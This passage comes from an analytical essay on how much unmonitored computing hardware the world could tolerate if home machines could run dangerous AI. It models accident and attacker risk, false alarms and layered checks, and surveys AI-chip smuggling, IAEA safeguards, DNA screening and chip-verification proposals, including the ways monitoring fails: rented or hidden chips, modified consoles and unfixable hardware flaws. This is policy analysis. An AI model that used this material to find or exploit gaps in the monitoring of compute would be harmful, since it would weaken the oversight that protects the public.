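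Puri then estimated the hardware needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns based on real cases. Ten V100s, an older Nvidia data-center chip, would be more than enough for any of them, and ten used ones cost only thousands of dollars. Common business and research tasks, such as training a recommendation engine, took more computation than the campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also apply to many harmless users.

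This is good evidence that useful models are shrinking, but it gives the first premise only limited support. Puri measured the size of models, which determines which machines can run them, but did not measure the computation used to train them. Even the best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may tune models to the benchmarks, and that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could carry out the campaigns. The campaigns are cumulative dangers, and Bostrom would not count any of them as devastation.

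In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in practical work may also be closing. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks for which customers pay the leading companies.

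If these delays hold, a gaming computer might be able to run a model with a dangerous capability within a year or two of that capability's first appearance in a data center, though training such a model at home might still be impractical. Scher's post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed a much larger model that was seven and a half months older, despite using about a tenth of the training computation. Once compressed, it is small enough to run on a good gaming computer, but training it took roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would occupy 16 H100s for about a year and a half or a single H100 for 25 years. For now, the models that people run at home come from organizations with large clusters, and those organizations choose whether to publish the weights.

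## How to calculate the leakage that can be tolerated

Even if a single unwatched machine could cause a whole catastrophe, the chance that it will might be 50% a year or one in a billion. The argument for near-total coverage assumes that someone will make the attempt (its third premise) and will find an unwatched machine (its fourth). Simple arithmetic can test both premises and give an estimate of how much leakage, meaning capable machines left outside coverage, the world could tolerate.

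Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, points out that a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe only when somebody uses it, "through error or terror". Tolerable leakage needs a different formula for each, because an accident can happen on any machine, while an attacker can seek out an unmonitored one.

### Accidents

Let N be the number of machines that could cause the catastrophe and u the share of them that nobody watches, so uN machines are unwatched. Let q be the chance that a particular unwatched machine causes the catastrophe by accident in a given year. Assume that watched machines never do.

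The chance that one unwatched machine gets through the year safely is 1 − q. The chance that they all do is (1 − q) multiplied by itself uN times. When q is tiny, that is almost exactly exp(−uNq), where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The chance of at least one accident is therefore:

yearly risk = 1 − exp(−uNq)

The product uNq is the expected number of accidents per year. When it is far below one, it nearly equals the probability of at least one accident in a year.

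Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, used the same mathematics to estimate how long a civilization survives once many of its members can end it. If E people or groups each have a yearly chance P of ending it, for any reason from hatred to ineptitude, the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are one billion capable machines and q is 0.8 in a billion. With no coverage, the expected number of accidents is 0.8 a year and the yearly risk is 55%. Watching half the machines lowers the risk to 33%, watching 90% lowers it to 8%, and watching 99% lowers it to 0.8%. So partial coverage can prevent most of the risk, even when a single accident would be fatal.

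This calculation assumes that accidents are equally likely on every machine. If the most careless owners are also the most likely to evade monitoring, coverage will prevent fewer accidents than calculated.

### Attackers who look for an unwatched machine

An attacker who finds that one machine is watched can try another. Criminologists call this kind of shift displacement, and it changes the result a great deal. Let A be the number of attackers active in a year, m the number of machines each of them can try, and s the chance that an attacker with an unwatched machine succeeds that year. If attackers pick machines at random, the chance that all m are watched is (1 − u)^m. The chance of finding at least one unwatched machine is therefore:

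g = 1 − (1 − u)^m

The expected number of successes per year is A × g × s, which takes the place of uNq:

yearly risk = 1 − exp(−A·g·s)

Bostrom's figure of one in a million gives 8,000 people for A. The other two inputs are invented: each attacker can try 100 machines, and an attacker who finds an unwatched machine has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That chance is low because the attacker still needs the model, the skill and a way past every other barrier. The table compares these attackers with the accidents above.

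| Coverage | Unwatched machines out of 1 billion | Yearly risk from accidents | Yearly risk from attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 55% | 55% |
| 50% | 500 million | 33% | 55% |
| 90% | 100 million | 8% | 55% |
| 99% | 10 million | 0.8% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 1 million | 0.08% | 7% |
| 99.99% | 100,000 | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 99.999% | 10,000 | 0.0008% | 0.08% |

Watching 90% of machines does almost nothing to stop these attackers. Each has 100 tries, and the chance that all 100 machines are watched is only about 1 in 38,000. Coverage starts to help when an attacker is likely to run out of tries before finding an unwatched machine, which happens when leakage falls to around one machine in m, or 1 in 100 in this example. The risk does not halve until coverage reaches about 99.5%. Beyond that, each tenfold cut in leakage reduces the risk about tenfold, as it does for accidents, but the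 first hundredfold cut only offsets the attackers' 100 tries.

Coverage must be even higher to reduce the risk much if there are more attackers than a catastrophe requires. Suppose the chance of success were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The world could then expect eight successes a year without coverage and five with 99% coverage, so the yearly risk would fall only from 99.97% to 99.4%. Coverage of 99.9% would reduce it to 53%.

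Sotos (2021) calculates in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that civilization would have a median survival time of 231 years if 3,000 molecular biologists each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending it. Adding one more such person would shorten that by only 28 days, so when thousands of people can cause a catastrophe, stopping a few of them reduces the risk very little.

The risk depends heavily on what happens when an attacker tries a watched machine. If the machine only refuses to run the dangerous program, the attacker can try another one. If one in ten of these attempts led to an arrest, most attackers would be arrested long before they used up their 100 tries, and the yearly risk at 99% coverage would be 7% instead of 40%. If every such attempt led to an arrest, nobody would get a second try, and the risk would fall to 0.8%, the same as for accidents. Coverage that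 identifies attackers can therefore reduce the risk far more than coverage that only blocks them, provided that the authorities can pick out the real attempts from a huge number of false alarms.

Attackers may also do better than searching at random. If someone publishes a list of unwatched computers or sells access to them, any attacker can find one, so g stays close to 1 until almost no unwatched computers are left.

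The risk also depends on where the unwatched machines are and who can use them. Suppose 1% of the world's capable machines, and 1% of the attackers, are in countries that allow no monitoring, while every machine elsewhere is watched. If attackers can use only machines in their own country, just 80 of the 8,000 have access to an unwatched one, and the yearly risk is 0.8%. If the other attackers can rent the unwatched machines over the internet, the risk goes back up to 55%, even though coverage is still 99%.

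### Risk over many years

A yearly risk of 0.8% may sound tolerable, but it accumulates. Over T years, the chance of at least one success is:

total risk = 1 − exp(−T·A·g·s)

At 99.99% coverage, the risk over a century is about 55%, roughly the same as the risk over one year with no coverage.

To keep the risk over the century near 1%, the expected number of successes has to be about 0.01. Without coverage it would be 80, so g has to be about 1 in 8,000. Each attacker has 100 tries, so roughly one machine in 800,000 can go unwatched, or 1,250 out of a billion. The same target for accidents would allow one unwatched machine in 8,000.

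The calculation assumes that nothing changes for a hundred years, which could be too optimistic. As a technology spreads, more people can misuse it. Sotos calculates that if their number grew by 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190.

The estimate could also be too pessimistic. Bostrom describes a vulnerability as closing when protective technology becomes good and cheap enough. If that took ten years instead of a hundred, the tolerable leakage would be about one machine in 80,000. Sotos suggests comparing the time a defense would take to develop with the time until the accumulated risk reaches 1%. In the example, 99.99% coverage keeps the risk below 1% for only about 15 months.

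Even a good defense may not end the danger. Sotos argues that biology may allow a great many attacks that each need a different defense, so a new vulnerability could appear each time one is fixed.

The century figure also assumes that 8,000 people are trying every year. Bostrom estimated how many people have such motives, not how many act on them in a given year. If each of them made a single one-year attempt at some point in a 50-year adult life, only about 160 would be active at any time. The yearly risk without any coverage would then be 1.6% instead of 55%, but the risk over a century would still be 80%.

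### Shares and absolute numbers

Scher and colleagues apply their point about absolute numbers to the AI chips that already exist. They argue that these chips would remain just as dangerous even if new ones, which inspectors can track from the factory, soon vastly outnumbered them. They are responding to the objection that the growth in new chips makes it unnecessary to find all the old ones, which would be difficult.

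In the accident formula, risk depends on uN, the number of unwatched chips. If one million of ten million chips are unwatched, leakage is 10%. If factories then make another 90 million chips, all of them watched, leakage falls to 1%, but uN is still one million, so the risk has not changed. A government could therefore report rising coverage for years without reducing the risk.

An attacker searching at random is less likely to find an unwatched machine when a smaller share of machines is unwatched. But an attacker who knows that the unwatched chips are all old can shop for second-hand ones. The relevant share is therefore the unwatched share of the machines an attacker would try, which in this case is still 10%.

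As smaller hardware becomes dangerous, inspectors also need higher coverage to keep the number of unwatched machines the same. If a million machines are capable of the dangerous use, leaving only 1,000 unwatched requires 99.9% coverage. If a billion are capable of it, the same limit requires 99.9999%. Algorithmic progress could cause such an increase by making consumer computers dangerous.

### Dangers that take many successes

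The calculation so far has assumed a weakest-link danger, in which one successful attempt is enough to cause disaster. Scher and colleagues treat a breakout to superintelligence this way, writing that it "cannot be allowed to happen even once". They contrast it with nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons gets much of the credit for how few states have them, although four states acquired them despite it: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never signed, and North Korea, which withdrew. Four failures in half a century can be a good record if the danger is cumulative, but with a weakest-link danger the first failure would already have caused the disaster.

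Suppose that a catastrophe requires 100 successes and that the world can expect 300 (both numbers are invented). The catastrophe is then practically certain. A measure that prevents nine in ten successes would lower the expected number to 30 and make the chance of reaching 100 negligible. The same measure would barely reduce the risk from a weakest-link danger, where one success is enough, because the chance of at least one is still practically 100% when 30 are expected. To bring that risk down to 1%, the expected number would have to fall to 0.01, a reduction of 99.997%.

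Near the threshold, small improvements greatly reduce the risk. If the expected number of successes falls from 120 to 80, the chance of reaching 100 drops from about 97% to 2%. The real drop would be more gradual, because successes are not independent. Bostrom expects that one such attack would lead more people to think of committing another.

Losses below the threshold can still be terrible. If 100 successful attacks would kill 1.2 billion people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, then 30 would kill 360 million. A policymaker would still want to prevent those deaths, but could do so gradually, since each attack prevented would save about 12 million lives.

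Attackers blocked on one machine can move to another. This displacement makes partial coverage less effective against cumulative dangers too. Preventing nine accidents in ten takes 90% coverage, but stopping nine in ten attackers who can each try 100 machines takes about 99.9%. Modest coverage is therefore enough only if the world could survive a few successes and attackers would find it hard to switch machines.

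### When nobody knows how many successes it takes

Bostrom's claim that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10% assumes we don't know how many successes a catastrophe would take. He explains his reasoning in words, but it is easy to reconstruct as a calculation.

Suppose that devastating civilization takes somewhere between 1 and 10,000 successes, a range of four orders of magnitude. Give each order of magnitude the same probability: 25% that the number is between 1 and 10, 25% that it is between 10 and 100, and so on. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. If n attackers each succeed once, the chance that they are enough is:

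risk = log₁₀(n) ÷ 4

With 10,000 successful attackers, the risk is 100%. Halving their number subtracts log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, from the numerator, so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 percentage points. At the two ends of Bostrom's estimate of the range, the risk would fall by 10 points for three orders of magnitude and by 5 for six.

| Successful attackers | Risk of devastation |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% |
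| 5,000 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 25% |

Cutting the number of attackers a hundredfold, from 10,000 to 100, removes half the risk. That is a substantial reduction, though a small one for stopping 99% of attackers. On these assumptions, each tenfold cut lowers the risk by the same 25 percentage points. Coverage has to be very high to achieve such cuts if attackers can look for other machines. If each attacker can try 100 machines, cutting the number who find an unwatched one a hundredfold requires 99.99% coverage.

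The formula becomes unreliable at the bottom of the range. It gives a risk of zero when one successful attacker is left, because a smooth distribution puts no special weight on exactly one being enough. But Bostrom has five roughly equally likely levels of destructiveness, and at the highest, one person can kill everyone. The last attacker would then pose a risk of about 20%, which only stopping that person would remove.

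The log-uniform distribution also only expresses ignorance, with no data to support it, and the result depends on the initial number of attackers. If there are only eight, the risk starts at 23%, because most of the numbers in the range are above eight. Halving the group to four then removes a third of the risk. Bostrom's conclusion that reducing the number of attackers hardly helps therefore depends on his assumption that there are a great many of them.

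### Which inputs decide the answer

For a weakest-link danger, there is a simple rule of thumb for the tolerable leakage when it is small. If r is the total risk that people are willing to accept over T years, then:

tolerable leakage ≈ r ÷ (T × A × m × s)

Multiplying any of the four numbers in the brackets by ten divides the tolerable leakage by ten, so the least certain number adds the most uncertainty to the answer. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the accepted risk at 1%. The alternative values are all invented.

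| Change to the example | Tolerable leakage |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 800,000 |
| The danger lasts 10 years instead of 100 | 1 in 80,000 |
| Each attacker can try 1 machine instead of 100 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Each attacker can try 10,000 machines | 1 in 80 million |
| The chance of success is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| The chance of success is 1 in 100 | 1 in 80 million |
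| There are 8 attackers instead of 8,000 | 1 in 750 |

The time matters least, because its plausible range covers only about one order of magnitude. Estimates of the other three could each be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. If two of them are lower than in the example, coverage may not be necessary. With eight attackers and a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, for instance, the risk over a century would be 0.8% even if no machines were monitored.

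Someone who is unsure about an input should average the risk over its possible values rather than use a middle value. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The value halfway between them, in orders of magnitude, is the original 1 in 10,000, which gave a tolerable leakage of 1 in 800,000. Averaging the risk over the two possibilities lowers the tolerable leakage to 1 in 4 million, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that attacks are easy.

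Attackers also differ in ability, but Sotos shows that this hardly complicates the formula as long as no attacker has more than about a 10% chance of success in a year. Someone three times as likely to succeed counts as three people. Ten well-funded groups with a 1 in 100 chance each would therefore add as much risk as 1,000 of the attackers in the example. Sotos's 2021 essay likewise equates a hostile superintelligence that has a 5% chance per year of ending civilization with 50,000 people who each have a one-in-a-million chance. Because a few capable attackers can add more risk than thousands of incompetent ones, stopping those few may be a better use of effort than covering more machines.

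### How many people would try

People with apocalyptic motives already exist, so there is some evidence about the number of attackers. There is almost no evidence about the number of tries or the chance of success, because nobody has yet been able to make such attacks.

Bostrom offers no data for the figure of one person in a million. He argues that people are so varied that, for any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction would choose it. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, make a similar argument but reach a much smaller number. Among roughly eight billion people, they consider it almost certain that "at least a handful" will decide to exterminate humanity. Human variety is a good reason to think that the number isn't zero, but we can't infer from it whether the number is eight or 8,000. In the example, the tolerable leakage would be 1 in 750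 with eight such people and 1 in 800,000 with 8,000.

Bostrom also uses his figure in a passage about people who would each destroy a city, and he lists extortion and revenge among their possible motives. Many of these people would not want to kill everyone, since an extortionist needs survivors to pay and a person seeking revenge usually has particular enemies. Bostrom observes that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than commit malicious hacking, although some of the motives are alike. The same reasoning suggests that fewer people would end the world than destroy a city. His figure is therefore probably too high for the strict weakest-link case, where the argument for near-total coverage most depends on it.

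Kallenborn and Ackerman find few ideologies that could lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilization. One is the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can replace it, which was held by Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Another is extreme environmentalism. The third is a strong form of negative utilitarianism, the moral view that reducing suffering matters most, though Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it.

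Even these groups do not all want everyone dead. RISE, a radical environmental group, planned to kill everyone except a few of its own revolutionaries, who would then repopulate the Earth, so it had no use for a weapon that would make the planet uninhabitable.

Terrorists' ambitions have also far exceeded their abilities. Aum Shinrikyo sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and even a device for causing earthquakes, but its subway attack killed 13 people. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause human extinction or the collapse of civilization in the near to medium term.

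That conclusion is less reassuring about a future in which AI supplies the ability. The reassurance comes from the fact that a lone individual would currently find such an attack much harder than a group would, and that most members of a group would have to share the same extreme motive. If an AI could do the work of the other members, one person with the motive might be enough. The record of failed attacks is good evidence that success has been difficult, but only weak evidence about how many people would try if it became easy.

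A rough calculation shows how much the threat depends on the number of people able to carry out an attack. Sotos searched the biomedical research database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015, and about 180,000 names appeared on five or more of them. If one in a million of those people belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the expected number would be 0.18, so probably nobody would have both the motive and the expertise. The same rate would produce 8,000 capable attackers only if the technology meant that practically everyone on Earth could carry out the attack, as easy nukes would. An AI that helped only people who were already skilled would add far fewer.

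None of this limits the number of people who might cause a catastrophe while believing that their AI was safe. If the law forbade their project, they too would look for unwatched machines, so the formula for attackers applies to them even though they mean no harm. Bostrom gives a reason to expect such people, which he and his co-authors call the unilateralist's curse. When many people share a goal but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone, the most mistaken of them may decide for everyone. If 100 groups each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model was safe to build, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would do so.

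Groups like that could easily outnumber terrorists who want to end the world, though laws and penalties would deter many of the groups.

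## How to judge the coverage a monitoring system would reach

The calculations so far assume that a watched machine is safe. In practice, inspectors may have a machine on their list without seeing what it does, or they may see a dangerous program without recognizing it. If a government announces 99% coverage, the number is of little use until we know what the government counts as covered.

### Four shares that multiply

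Monitoring stops a dangerous use only if inspectors have the machine on their register, observe what it is running, recognize the use as dangerous, and intervene before it does harm. Each step's success rate is measured among the cases that passed the previous step. The rates below are invented.

| Step | Success rate | Cases left out of 1,000 dangerous uses |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is registered | 99% | 990 |
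| Inspectors observe it | 95% | 941 |
| They recognize the danger | 90% | 846 |
| They intervene in time | 80% | 677 |

This government could truthfully announce that it has registered 99% of machines. But coverage is 94% if it includes only machines that somebody monitors, and the system stops just 68% of dangerous uses. Registering 99.99% of machines would add less than one percentage point to that last figure, while raising recognition to 99% would add almost seven.

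When the miss rates at each step are small, they roughly add up. A system with four steps that misses 1% at each step misses about 4% overall. To stop 99.99% of dangerous uses, it could miss only about one case in 40,000 at each step.

As with leakage, the rates have to describe the machines that attackers use. If half of all dangerous uses happen on unregistered machines, registration has a success rate of 50%, even if 99% of all machines are registered.

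Inspectors can measure some of a monitoring system's coverage by sampling. If they pick machines at random and find that all of them are registered, they can be about 95% confident that the unregistered share is below 3 divided by the number they checked. Showing that the share is below 1 in 100,000 would mean checking about 300,000 machines and finding every one registered. But inspectors cannot randomly sample machines that people are hiding, so the estimate is least reliable for those machines, which matter most.

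### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has decades of experience with a similar problem. Its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They plan their work around the "significant quantity," roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses along the way. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

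The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) compares these times with how quickly the agency aims to discover a diversion.

| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
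| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Under the goal for metal, a state could finish the parts weeks before anyone notices. Cochran finds this puzzling, and adds that even a month is too short for diplomatic pressure to work. Limited resources and resistance from member states also kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

Detection probability is another planning target. The agency's glossary gives the example of an inspection with a 50% chance of finding gross defects in fresh fuel. A state that had to get a diversion past six independent inspections of this kind would have less than a 2% chance of escaping detection. The advisers who proposed numerical goals in 1977 included one for the probability of a false alarm. They described all the numbers as provisional guidelines for planning, and the agency accepted them as such.

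Some uncertainty is unavoidable. At plants that extract plutonium from used fuel, Cochran writes, the recorded and measured amounts of material typically differ by 0.5% to 1% of what passes through. For a small plant handling 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is half to one significant quantity, and some commercial plants are ten times as large. Inspectors can therefore have every container on their register and still be unable to rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. Cochran also considers the significant quantity far too high, citing estimates that a bomb takes only 1 to 6 kilograms of plutonium, depending on its power and the builder's skill.

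Nuclear safeguards can tolerate some gaps because very small losses of material are not enough for a weapon, turning larger losses into a weapon takes time, and the states under inspection have a great deal to lose from discovery. A limit of 16 AI chips outside monitored facilities works similarly, since a cluster of that size would need two years for a forbidden training run. These protections don't apply to running a finished model on a home computer, because one machine is enough, the answer may come within seconds, and the apocalyptic residual (people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves) does not care about discovery.

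The agency also distinguishes between checking a state's declarations and looking for undeclared activity. It concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has accepted an additional protocol giving inspectors wider access and the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity. Even this system has large exemptions. The agency's conclusions about China, France, Russia, the UK and the US covered only material in selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

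### How many AI chips have gone missing

US export controls have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity and a third of China's, enough for 41,000 clusters of 16 H100-equivalents each.

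The range is so wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and news reports describe almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that companies allegedly diverted or could not account for. Epoch AI assumes that these cases make up between 10% and 80% of all diversion. Its middle value of 25% draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI also makes a separate estimate based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents.

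An earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips. Epoch AI's figures are 169,000 for that year and 280,000 for 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, which is as much power as a million or more H100s would draw. The investigative nonprofit C4ADS (2026) warns that the diversions it found in public records "almost certainly understate" the true volume.

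Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate on December 3, 2026. The number of diverted chips was still unknown afterwards, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026).

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, shows how far a register can differ from what inspectors see. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found about 86,000 of them, or 63%. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling any chips.

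Finding every chip would not have shown who was using them. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and Grunewald notes that such rentals were generally legal. In November 2026 the US government prohibited Chinese companies from renting large quantities of the chips they are not allowed to buy. An inspector enforcing that rule has to know who is using a chip remotely as well as where it is.

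Comparing independent records can expose gaps that no single record shows. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Checks like this take little effort, and a monitoring system could do them routinely.

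*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls include no means of verifying where a chip goes after its sale, so inspectors who followed each chip from the factory would probably lose fewer than 3%. But 3% is 3,000 in every 100,000, and near-total coverage allows only a handful. These chips are also expensive and come mostly from one company, and the US government was trying hard to keep them out of one country. Home computers would be much harder to follow.

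### DNA orders

Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both. The group has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's commercial gene-synthesis capacity.

That figure is the share of the market that has promised to screen orders, though it is often quoted as the share of dangerous orders that screening would stop. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus in an authorized test. Screening software can improve quickly, however. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft tested it on toxins that AI had redesigned. The software missed many of the versions most likely to work, but caught about 97% of them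 after its developers updated it.

A buyer can also try another company if one turns them away. If the consortium covered 80% of the market and a buyer picked suppliers at random in proportion to their capacity, there would be about an even chance that at least one of the first three was outside the consortium. Screening can still stop buyers who are careless or give up easily, but it would stop far fewer than 80% of determined attackers.

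### What chip verification could do

Two reviews from 2026 examine how well inspectors could monitor AI chips under an international agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into tracking new chips, finding hidden existing ones, and making sure that monitored chips are not used for anything forbidden. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to being usable.

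Registering new chips looks feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and a single firm makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center. If that failed, governments could stop production. Checking a chip's location later also seems practical. Trusted servers can time how long a signal takes to come back from the chip. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Setting up and maintaining a network of these servers would cost under $1 million over several years, by one estimate.

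The main difficulty is finding chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI on 20.2 million AI chips. Public information was enough to trace 15.7 million of them (78%) to an owner, but Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15%. That search covered only large sites, so a determined effort would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips might still be unaccounted for.

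The coverage a monitoring system would reach depends heavily on the size of the clusters it has to find. Satellites can usually find a data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents because its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of its size. A data center with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or a hotel. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and uses the same type of air conditioning as 43% of US commercial buildings. Millions of ordinary businesses each use at least as much electricity as it does.

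The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit is thin. It comes from one open-source project, whose software found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but their opponents may also hide data centers on purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could then escape notice.

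Methods for recognizing dangerous uses are less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. But those tests took place in cooperative data centers, and nobody has systematically tested such software against users who disguise their work. Telling a dangerous model from a harmless one is also harder than telling training from other computing.

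The tools that would help most with a treaty are the furthest from ready. Chips that count their own operations, or shut down without a valid license, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so governments that started today would wait five and a half to eight years. Physical inspection is available now, but it takes a lot of staff and cannot be continuous.

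Neither review shows that inspectors would intervene in time. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what governments would do next. They also exclude consumer GPUs and ordinary processors, leaving to further research whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. So their cautious optimism about tracking new AI chips is not evidence that anyone could monitor home computers. The few factories that make AI chips also make the most advanced consumer chips, so it might be possible to register new ones, but registration would not find the machines people already own.

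### Ten million false alarms

Suppose monitoring reached every computer and phone, 10 billion machines (an invented figure), and gave one false alarm a year for every 1,000 machines. That would be 10 million false alarms a year, or about 27,000 a day. Even if the system flagged all 8,000 attackers in the earlier example, only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. If only 160 of them were active that year, the share would be about one in 62,500.

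This is an instance of the base-rate problem, which arises whenever people search for something very rare:

share of alarms that are real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

For half the alarms to be real, the system could wrongly flag fewer than one machine in a million each year.

Monitoring would still be possible with 10 million false alarms. If each took an investigator ten hours, 50,000 people working full time could deal with them all in a year. Governments could afford that to prevent a global catastrophe. Speed is a bigger worry, because someone can get dangerous instructions from a model within seconds, while an investigation may take days to begin. Investigators who clear more than a thousand innocent people for every attacker may also stop taking alarms seriously.

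One false alarm per 1,000 machines a year is also optimistic. If software wrongly flagged 5% of machines at each check, one round of checks would produce 500 million false alarms, and daily checks would produce more than 180 billion a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rate for systems that detect AI training from power consumption.

A second check could remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it cleared 99% of them but also wrongly cleared 10% of the real alarms. That would leave 100,000 false alarms and 7,200 real ones, so about one in 15 would be real. But the system would now miss 800 attackers. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a cumulative danger, but for a weakest-link danger it could leave most of the risk in place. Stopping 99.99% of attackers would require a second check that wrongly cleared no more than one in 10,000 real alarms,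 and such a check would probably let through many more false ones.

Many harmless uses would also raise reasonable suspicion. A vaccine researcher may ask a model the same questions as somebody planning an epidemic, and a monitor could tell them apart only with information from outside the computer.

### Prevention built into the chip

A chip that blocked forbidden programs would change this calculation. It would recognize and stop a program in one almost immediate step, without anyone having to investigate an alarm first. A mistake would interrupt somebody's work and perhaps lead to an appeal, but it would not require a search of their home. Inspectors would also not need a constant stream of information from every machine. Coverage would depend on how many machines contained the mechanism and how often it worked.

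The chip would still have to tell forbidden programs from permitted ones. Allowing only approved code would make this easier, but an approved program that runs AI models could still run a dangerous model unless models also needed approval. A chip that blocks attackers without identifying them also leaves them free to try another machine, which is why blocking alone was so much less effective than arrests in the earlier calculation.

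Old machines would also be a problem for many years. Suppose owners replaced a tenth of all computers each year, chosen at random. After ten years, 35% of the original machines would still be in use, and it would take more than a century to get down to 1 in 100,000. Most computers wear out sooner than that, and old ones are slower. But some people would keep old machines because those machines lacked the new chip, and better algorithms would make old hardware more capable.

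Phones and game consoles are the closest precedent, since many of them run only software that the manufacturer has approved. In 2009, the developer of Cydia, the main store for unapproved iPhone apps, estimated that about 10% of iPhone and iPod Touch owners had installed it. The same year, Microsoft reportedly banned up to a million modified Xbox 360 consoles from an online service with about 20 million members, or up to about 5%, not counting modified consoles it hadn't detected.

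Later devices have done much better. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, went about a decade without anyone publicly getting it to run pirated games, even though attackers owned the machines and could take as long as they liked. But it was a single product with a narrow purpose from one company, whereas people buy general-purpose computers to run their own software. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that security features designed for data centers may not be as effective in other devices.

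These companies could tolerate some modified consoles, since each one costs them only a few sales. A bigger difficulty for near-total coverage is that a single flaw can affect many machines at once. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in the Nintendo Switch that no software update could repair in the more than 14 million consoles already sold. A year later, a similar flaw came to light in every iPhone from the 4s to the X.

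An accurate coverage figure has to include the chance that a single flaw will defeat monitoring on many machines at once. Suppose a mechanism normally works on all but 1 machine in 100,000, but there is a 5% chance each year that someone finds an unfixable flaw affecting a fifth of all machines. The expected share of machines that escape monitoring in the first year is then about 1%, or 1,000 times the normal share.

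## How to estimate what layers of partial measures achieve

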